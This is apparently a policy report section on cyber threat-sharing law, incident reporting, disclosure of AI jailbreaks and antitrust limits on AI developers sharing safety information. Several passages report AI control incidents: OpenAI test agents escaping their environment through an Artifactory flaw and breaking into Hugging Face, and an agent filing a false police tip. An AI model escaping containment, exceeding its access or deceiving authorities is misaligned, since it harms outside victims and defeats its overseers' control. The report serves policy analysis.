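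| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures | Price-fixing and dividing up markets remain illegal |
| Public records | Exempts shared information from federal, state and local disclosure laws | Does not cover what a company publishes itself |
| Regulatory use | Stops regulators from using shared information against a company's lawful activity | Regulators may draw on it when they write security rules |
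| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing does not waive either | Does not create protection that the company lacked before |

The antitrust exemption went further than a 2014 policy statement in which the competition authorities had said they were unlikely to object to such exchanges.

A company may share threat data only for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It must also protect the data it receives and follow any restrictions the sender has set. Under the U.S. Code, it may monitor another organisation's systems only with written consent.

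When a company shares information with the federal government, the Act's liability protection generally applies only if the information goes through the Department of Homeland Security. The October 2026 guidance on AI agents asks companies to send voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, which belong to other departments. A developer that followed this guidance might therefore lack liability protection even for the parts of its report that qualified as threat indicators.

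The word "lawful" in the limit on regulators also matters for AI. A bank that shares details of an attack on its own network has usually done nothing illegal, but a developer whose agent broke into someone else's server may have acted unlawfully. A regulator could then argue that the limit does not apply.

### Temporary renewals since 2025

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, expecting to review it in 2025. Since then, lawmakers have let it lapse twice and have renewed it only for short periods:

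| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Restored by a temporary funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Renewed, with effect back to the first expiry |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by a law signed on 2 September |

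None of this changed the protections. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February renewal altered only the expiry date. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes that renewal as retroactive. Companies that had shared information during the gaps therefore regained their protection, though their lawyers could not have counted on this at the time.

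The Act's most prominent opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any renewal to address his concerns about free speech. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) calls him a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep this provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). They argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws at machine speed, so defenders need to share information without waiting for legal advice.

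In early December the Act was days from expiring, and the defence bill was unfinished. The White House was preparing for another temporary funding law that would run until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Congress could attach another extension of the Act to that law, as it has done before.

It is unclear how much harm the lapses have done. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the gap in autumn 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, or relied on contracts with their ISACs. But Perkins Coie describes legal doubts during the gap about taking part in the centres at all. Existing members of an exchange may be willing to continue through a six-week lapse, but a company deciding whether to join has a good reason to wait.

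### The government's automated service

The 2015 Act also led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. It passes indicators directly between computers, so a company's filters can act on a warning before anyone has read it.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in September 2024 that use of the service had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Participants shared 93% fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organisations that supply data.

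The Act was in force throughout those years, so a loss of legal protection cannot explain the decline. Companies seem to need a practical reason to contribute as well as protection from lawsuits. The inspector general's explanation also suggests that an exchange can depend heavily on one large contributor. This is a particular risk for AI because few companies train frontier models. If one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members stopped sharing, the others could lose much of the information they receive.

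The 93% figure measures the volume of indicators, which is a crude guide to their usefulness. An internet address that attackers abandoned last month counts as much as one they are using today. The figure also leaves out what companies tell each other through their ISACs.

One of those centres, the Multi-State ISAC, serves state and local governments, many of which cannot afford much security staff. A senator wrote in a letter to Homeland Security, published by Senate Democrats, that there "could not be a worse time" to weaken the centre, given the effect frontier AI is about to have on cybersecurity. The senator also asked for a national plan by 1 July 2026 for responding to AI-enabled hacking.

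### Reporting a flaw to the maker first

Threat sharing mostly concerns attacks that have started. Coordinated disclosure deals with a flaw that attackers may not have discovered yet, and usually works like this:

1. The finder, often an independent researcher, privately tells the company or project that makes the software.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and prepares a repair, known as a patch.
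3. The finder and maker agree when to publish. Many finders set a limit in advance so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and makers, normally allows 45.
4. The flaw receives a public identifier in a catalogue called CVE, so that everyone who uses the software can check whether they have the affected version and install the patch.

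Log4Shell, a serious flaw discovered in 2021, shows how the process can go wrong. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China privately reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software, on 24 November. Details leaked online on 9 December, as Apache was finishing its fix, and attackers began using them almost at once. The shared identifier, CVE-2021-44228, then helped thousands of organisations look for the same flaw.

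Chinese authorities later suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, reportedly because it had not told them about the flaw promptly. Telling the maker first protects users because the maker can repair the software. A government that learns of an unrepaired flaw can warn its own agencies, but it could also give the flaw to its hackers. The reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force raises a similar concern, since it would collect jailbreaks for a government that also conducts cyber operations.

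AI models now find software flaws themselves, possibly faster than makers can repair them. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help with this. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with voluntary help from AI developers and infrastructure operators. It checks reported flaws, removes duplicates and passes the results to software makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon. Industry groups told Congress in July that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 Act, Federal News Network reports.

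Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not for weaknesses in AI models themselves. OpenAI's report to JFrog about Artifactory concerned ordinary software, and normal disclosure worked well for it.

### Mandatory reports from victims

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will make some of this voluntary sharing mandatory. Congress passed it so that CISA could help victims quickly, spot patterns across industries and warn other likely targets. Companies do not have to comply until CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

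Under the version CISA proposed in April 2024, the duty would apply to organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, finance, health care and information technology. Most companies too large to count as small businesses under the government's size limits would have to report, as would some smaller organisations, such as certain hospitals. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

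An organisation would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, counted from when it reasonably believes one has happened. If it pays a ransom, it would have 24 hours from the payment, even if the attack did not otherwise need reporting. It would also have to send updates when it learned something new. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists the main signs that an incident is substantial:

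- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone has seen, altered or blocked access to data or systems;
- a serious impact on safety and resilience;
- significant disruption to operations;
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a supplier.

A company could avoid a separate report if it had already reported to another federal agency that shares such information with CISA. The proposal would also require companies to keep records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA could subpoena information and ultimately go to court.

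The 2022 Act also protects the reports it requires. Outsiders cannot obtain them through public-records laws, plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence, and regulators generally may not punish a company based on information obtained only from its report. As in aviation, the protection does not cover the underlying conduct. If a company fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA may pass what it obtains to regulators and prosecutors, which gives companies a reason to report before anyone asks.

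CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, but CISA has not published the final text, so the rule's scope could still change.

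Much of the delay comes from a dispute over scope. Companies complained that the proposal covered too many of them and would flood CISA with reports about minor incidents. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that they also wanted CISA to align the rule better with the reports that other agencies already require. More than 1,200 people took part in public meetings about the rule in June 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The companies' objections closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's arguments about AI incidents. More than four years after the law passed, nobody has had to file a report under it, which shows how settling every definition first can delay reporting.

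### Jailbreaks without a clean patch

A software patch usually fixes a specific vulnerability, and the maker can test the fix. A jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to language, so after a developer blocks one wording, a slightly different one may still work. The developer can train the model to refuse more often or add a filter to catch dangerous answers, but either measure can also block legitimate users, such as a biologist with an ordinary question about a virus.

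A disclosure deadline is harder to apply when a flaw is only partly fixed. If a jailbreak worked in 90% of attempts when the researcher reported it and works in 5% after 90 days, the developer has made progress, but publication would still help attackers. The researcher and developer could agree in advance on a success rate that counts as repaired. They could also publish a general description on time and give the full technique only to developers and trusted testers. The deadline would then still put pressure on the developer without giving everyone a working attack.

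Public identifiers would be only partly useful for AI flaws. A CVE entry lists which versions of a product users should replace, but someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot install a patch. The developer changes the model for everyone at once, which is faster than waiting for thousands of companies to update their software. If people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, the developer cannot make them replace it. An identifier could still help developers confirm that they are discussing the same jailbreak.

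The 2015 Act may not protect an exchange of jailbreaks either. Its definitions concern threats to computer systems and the information in them. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent send a company's files to a stranger fits these definitions well. A jailbreak that produces advice on making a nerve agent defeats a safeguard, but the computer running the model keeps working and nobody steals data from it, so the technique is probably not a "cyber threat indicator" under the Act, however dangerous it is. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but that alone would not protect the sharing of such jailbreaks.

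### Signatures and behaviour

Threat sharing works best when an attack leaves a signature, a recognisable sign that other organisations can look for. Some AI incidents leave signatures too. After the Hugging Face breach, a list of the internet addresses and stolen credentials the agents had used could have helped other companies check whether the agents had visited them too.

Those details lost most of their value for prevention once OpenAI stopped the agents, because another developer's agents would use different addresses and credentials. It remained useful to know how the agents had got around their limits, but no filter can block that as it would block a malicious file. A developer would have to search its own logs for similar behaviour and then change its test environment.

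In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it should not have reached, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". This is slightly overstated, because agents often get out through ordinary software flaws, as OpenAI's did through one in Artifactory. But patching that flaw did not remove the agents' tendency to look for a way around their limits. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

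A useful report about behaviour therefore needs more context than an indicator does. The recipient would want to know what task the agent had, which tools it could use, what blocked it and what it tried next. People have to write and read most of this, so developers could not simply copy the automated service. Companies may also hesitate to reveal that much about an unreleased model.

### When the reporter caused the incident

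Cybersecurity law mostly treats the company that reports as the victim. In a control incident, the company's own AI system is the source, and the victim may be someone else who does not know what happened. Protection meant to encourage victims to report would then benefit the company that caused the damage.

If the proposed rule under the 2022 Act had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, provided it was large enough to be covered. OpenAI would not have had to report it merely because its agents were responsible, so CISA could have learned about the attack without learning whose system carried it out.

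But OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents took over Artifactory on its own network. OpenAI is a large information technology company, so the proposed rule would probably have covered it. If the takeover counted as substantial, a report would have been due on 8 July, 72 hours after staff discovered it and three days before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that its test agents did not act "without lawful authority" on its own systems, but it did not yet know that they were responsible.

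This is earlier than the AI laws of California, New York and Europe would have required, because their deadlines run from a later discovery or depend on more serious harm. A duty to report intrusions could therefore alert the government to some control incidents before anyone recognised them as such. It would not help with the Philadelphia tip or the visa applications, because filling in a public form is not an intrusion.

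### Plans for an AI sharing centre

The Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Unlike existing ISACs, which each serve one industry, it would cover a technology that every industry uses. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably let AI companies exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

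Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave the last detailed public update on the centre on 3 February 2026. He said a draft memo was still circulating among the agencies, with several options under consideration and no timetable. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened.

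Several such groups now exist or have been proposed. The Forum's members already had their own agreement, and Gold Eagle now handles software flaws that AI discovers. In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations associated with Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its draft principles include confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations and governance that no single company can control. SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems, so it could include developers outside the Forum. It was still a proposal when Infosecurity Magazine described it, and its backers were asking others to help write the rules.

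SAFE suits control incidents better than the Action Plan's ISAC, which was mainly meant to help infrastructure operators defend against threats. Prompt notice to affected organisations would also have helped the Philadelphia police. But the draft principles alone create no legal protection, and a company that described how its agent had entered someone's server could not be sure that the 2015 Act covered the report.

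The government has not decided who should coordinate threat data sharing and incident reporting. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force, and that experts think the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Force has created subcommittees on working with those operators and on incident reporting. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes giving the coordinating role to another body, an "AI threat fusion center".

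The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to establish why major cyber incidents happened, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate or punish anyone, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill would separate investigation from punishment, as aviation investigators do, though a board inside CISA would be less independent than the NTSB. The board could suit a case like the Hugging Face breach, but an agent's false tip to the police would be unlikely to count as a major cyber incident, so developers would still need somewhere else to report it.

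## Competition law and safety information shared between rivals

The 2015 Act's exemption from antitrust (competition) law probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, or a test showing that a new model is dangerous, so the ordinary rules on what rivals may tell each other would apply. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

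### How an exchange can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakeries tell each other every Sunday what they will charge on Monday, each can raise its prices knowing that the other won't undercut it, even if neither has promised anything. Exchanging information can therefore harm customers almost as much as agreeing on prices.

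Exchanges can also benefit customers, so they are not automatically illegal. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Release Policy Statement on Antitrust Implications of Information Sharing* explains that the agencies apply a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits of an exchange against the likely harm to competition. Courts do much the same. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that told each other their latest prices to particular customers. Together they supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. In 2001 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit over oil companies' salary surveys go ahead, partly because the figures were current, detailed and unavailable to the employees.

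The main considerations are:

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Technical, such as how an attack works | Prices, costs, output, business plans |
| Age | Historical | Current, or about the future |
| Detail | Totals for a whole industry | Figures for one company or customer |
| Availability | Already public | Known only to the rivals |
| Market | Many competitors | A few large companies |
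| Effects | Better or safer products | Higher prices, less output or innovation |

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, which counts against them under competition law when they share information. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, nonetheless called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Recent business information is also the riskiest kind to share, but a jailbreak warning is most useful on the day someone discovers the jailbreak. The legality of a safety exchange therefore depends heavily on what kind of information it contains.

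Courts are much stricter about agreements to limit output. An agreement between rivals to fix prices, produce less or divide up customers is unlawful "per se" if it serves no legitimate joint project, meaning a court will not consider arguments about its benefits. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* contrasts these "naked" agreements with restrictions that support a real collaboration, which courts judge under the rule of reason. For example, two developers that build a safety test together could probably agree not to publish its questions.

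Safety is a weak defence for a restriction on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on price competition between engineers. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act.

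### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing cyber threat information. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the agencies had found that some companies were reluctant to share because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

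The agencies reached this conclusion by applying the rule of reason. Sharing threat data makes networks more secure and efficient, which benefits customers. The data is usually technical, such as the signature that identifies a piece of malware, so it is very different from prices or business plans. It is also limited in type, and according to the Department of Justice announcement, the agencies think sharing it is unlikely to harm competition.

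Bill Baer, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the question an "antitrust no-brainer". He told companies to leave out recent, current or future prices, costs, output levels and anything else that could help them coordinate, according to Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014).

The 2014 statement followed the agencies' existing policy. Cooley's *FTC and DOJ* traces the reasoning to a business-review letter from October 2000, in which the Justice Department approved an electricity research institute's plan for competitors to share information about physical and cyber threats. In such letters, the department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The 2014 statement gave companies less assurance than a law would have. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity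 Information* (2014) points out that it contained neither liability protection nor a safe harbour.

The agencies issued the statement 20 months before the 2015 Act, although a 2026 legal summary on Mondaq describes them as having written it against the backdrop of the Act. They had therefore concluded that such sharing was generally lawful before Congress exempted any of it, and similar reasoning could apply to AI safety information without a new exemption.

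Companies have less general guidance than they had in 2014. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, reports that they asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### Four examples, from safest to riskiest

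A developer might send its rivals the wording of a new jailbreak, the types of model it works on and a filter that blocks it. This is technical information about a threat, and nobody could use it to predict the developer's prices, so the 2014 reasoning applies almost exactly. The Mondaq summary makes the same comparison for model vulnerabilities and incident reports. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment should therefore also be safe to share, provided the company leaves out irrelevant business details, such as a contract it lost because of the escape.

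The risk rises if the companies decide together what to do about a customer. A developer may close the account of a customer it suspects of copying its model, but if six developers agree to refuse that customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify such copying. Just Security reports that they had not discussed how to counter it. This caution is easier to understand than caution about jailbreaks, because signs of copying can include information about customers.

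A dangerous test result on an unreleased model is a harder case. If the model can guide someone through making a virus, other developers should know, because their own models may soon be able to do the same. But the result also shows how advanced the model is, and perhaps that a launch is near. A rival that learned from this that it was well ahead might feel less pressure to improve its own product.

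A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this exchange, and the safety benefit could be substantial. The developer could reduce the risk by describing only the danger and the test that revealed it, leaving out overall performance scores and product plans. It could also send the message only to the recipients' safety staff, or ask an outside body to combine results from several companies. With those precautions the exchange seems defensible, although no American court appears to have ruled on a similar one.

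A planned release date is far more sensitive because it concerns a specific product and a future event. A rival that knew the date could delay its own model without fear of losing customers. In 2014 the agencies also warned against sharing that could help rivals coordinate on innovation, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). National Law Review cites the case the FTC settled with Bosley, a hair-restoration company whose chief executive had exchanged business plans, including future products, with the head of a competitor.

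A developer rarely has a good safety reason to tell rivals when a new model will go on sale. Rivals can check their own models for a dangerous ability without knowing that date. If software makers need time to repair flaws that the new model can find, the developer can warn them and the government directly. It can also announce the date publicly, so that customers learn it at the same time as competitors.

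The riskiest example is an agreement to delay training, such as a promise by three developers not to start a larger training run for six months, because it goes beyond exchanging information. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that enforcers could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Just Security, which favours allowing some joint delays, accepts that coordinating limits on a model's release could be a per se violation. The companies would ask for the rule of reason because their aim was safety, but they would have to explain why the 1978 ruling does not defeat that argument.

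The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge some joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the companies notify the government. The law firm Holland & Knight describes this protection as partial. An agreement not to carry out research also fits the Act poorly. A developer can pause on its own without these legal problems, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, but it may lose business to competitors that carry on.

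### The Banks–Schiff bill

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that could cover all four examples. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
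- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these dangers;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

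The fourth item would cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents evaded OpenAI's controls. It might not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not obviously make itself harder to control. This omission would probably matter little, since describing how a model filled in a web form is unlikely to break antitrust law anyway.

The companies would have to act in good faith and almost solely for security. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses. If sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith and purpose, so the exemption would be a defence in court but could not guarantee that nobody would sue.

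A second part of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI for the same purpose. They would first have to give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the extent of the restriction. The bill does not require the department's approval or set a waiting period. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so a customer or competitor harmed by the delay might never learn of it. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risk.

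The bill is weakly drafted on release timing. It states that its information-sharing part does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, but it does not say the same about joint delays. That part also bars companies from exchanging prices and costs but does not mention release dates. A company could therefore argue that a planned release date related to a covered risk, though it would still have to show that it shared the date for security reasons.

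*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. That description fits the sharing of information about copied models, which is probably the least controversial part. The provision on joint delays would change existing law much more. An earlier House version, proposed in June by Republican Representative Bob Latta (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), also covered delays but required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department. The July bill does not require notice to the FTC.

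The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its later progress is unclear. Bloomberg's September story, carried by Claims Journal, cites one unnamed person who said that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Gold's report (2026) is headlined *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, which claims only that they tried. The defence bill has stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed in July. MeriTalk's November description of the House version did not mention the AI exemption.

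If Congress does not pass the exemption by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass after the change of control.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei's request for a waiver came with a proposal that developers slow down together. Three days later, at Georgetown University, Ferguson said in what he described as a personal opinion that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, "all of my alarm bells go off". He worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing companies cooperate. Some smaller developers raised similar objections. But Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force,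 which demanded a few weeks later that companies disclose their incidents, so he does not seem to be sceptical of disclosure itself.

Two officials from the previous administration also rejected an exemption, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, wrote that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. This is true, but it leaves open whether two developers may discuss a danger. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, addressed that question more directly, saying that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

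The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, was more open to a change. On 17 September he said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

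There has been no public sign of new guidance, or of a business-review letter on AI safety. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' anonymous answers to its questions about joint slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One expert noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

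An article in Just Security makes the fullest case for legislation. Its writers had worked on an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. They argue that a researcher who finds an urgent risk may have to wait for company lawyers to study the facts before sharing it, and may decide not to share it at all. Official opinions often take months. Small companies have fewer lawyers to ask, and the Forum's agreement does not cover them.

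They also point out that agency guidance cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. American plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can receive three times their losses. Private claims can be large in Europe too. In 2020 the European Commission fined buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. By mid-2026 sellers were claiming more than €10 billion in damages, according to Mondaq's article on the chemicals industry. That case concerned prices, so it offers little guidance on sharing information about jailbreaks, but claims of that size may still worry a cautious lawyer.

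For technical information, the enforcers have the better argument about what the law permits, but the companies are right that guidance would leave some risk of a lawsuit. A narrow law could address that risk. Joint delays are different because exempting them would probably legalize some agreements that are now illegal. Companies that want such an exemption should have to obtain the government's approval and publish at least the length of the delay, but the bill doesn't require them to do either.

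### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without formally agreeing to do so. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software, notes that enforcers can rely on a concerted practice or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

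Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an exchange of information can restrict competition "by object" if the information is sensitive enough to remove uncertainty about what a rival will do. Examples include information about future prices, production capacity and product features that matter to customers. In these cases, the Commission need not prove that the exchange had any effect. For less sensitive information, it has to examine the likely effects, taking into account how concentrated the market is and how old and detailed the data is.

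The guidelines also put responsibility on the recipient. If a company sends its plans to a competitor, the law generally presumes that the competitor took them into account unless it clearly objected or reported the message to the authorities. A single message can be enough. A safety team that received a jailbreak warning with a rival's launch plans attached would therefore be wise to object promptly to receiving the plans.

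Companies can defend a restriction by showing that it produces benefits, that customers receive a fair share of them, that it is necessary and that enough competition remains. An exchange limited to the details of a jailbreak should rarely need this defence. An exchange about a dangerous test result would be easier to defend if it left out product plans. A joint delay in training would be hard to justify as necessary, because a regulator could ask why each company had not paused by itself. The four examples therefore rank in roughly the same order as under American law.

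### Law, caution and convenience

Competition law explains very little of the silence about AI incidents. It mainly concerns what rivals tell each other, so a report to a government, a victim or the public would seldom raise a problem. It does not explain why Anthropic did not tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip sooner, or why OpenAI, according to California, left most of its loss-of-control incidents unpublished.

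Competition law restricts rivals from exchanging release dates or agreeing to delay training. Developers need do neither to share what went wrong in an incident or how to fix a flaw. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's work with two competitors without a waiver supports his argument.

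Caution about competition law probably holds back some exchanges, especially about dangerous capabilities and customers suspected of copying models. Meserole's testimony is evidence of this, though he represents companies that would benefit from clearer protection. In cybersecurity, use of the government's automated service fell sharply while the 2015 Act was fully in force, which suggests that an exemption would help less than those companies hope.

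A company that does not want competitors to know how advanced its model is can blame antitrust law, and outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers or its product managers made the decision. The Forum's member companies could test whether the law really prevents sharing by asking the Justice Department for a business-review letter on their agreement. Just Security's objection that these letters take months is reasonable for a single urgent warning, but much weaker for an arrangement that has existed since March 2025. The electricity institute obtained its letter for a continuing exchange, and the Forum could do the same without waiting for Congress.

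## What smaller developers object to

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver on 12 September 2026. The next day Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto developer Cohere, answered with *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay on Cohere's website. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them," he says. He calls the largest American developers a cartel for wanting to set both the safety rules and the pace of progress. Two days later he told a conference that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, as Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*.

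Cohere and the Paris company Mistral are small only relative to the largest AI developers. Fortune (2026) counts them among the only prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Cohere is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at roughly $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Mistral recently raised €3 billion, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). Either company could pay a few people to handle incident reports, but a start-up with ten employees could not.

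### Critics of reporting and critics of regulation

Most of these critics object to something broader than incident reporting. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's plan would have outside evaluators work inside each company and report incidents, among other tasks. Gomez objects mainly to the parts of the plan in which the largest companies would agree on standards and slow down together. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they still want structured safety talks.

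Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe also warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he points to the EU's AI Act, which includes a duty to report serious incidents, as a better model. He therefore objects to companies writing their own rules, not to incident reporting.

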